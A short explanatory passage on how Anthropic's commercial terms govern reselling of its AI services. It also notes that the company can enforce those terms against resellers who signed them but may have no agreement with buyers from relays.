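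Most of the rules on resale are in contracts. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from reselling its services without its express approval, so the company decides who may resell, what they must check and how quickly they must act on a warning. It can enforce those terms against a reseller that has signed them, but someone who buys from a relay may have no agreement with Anthropic.
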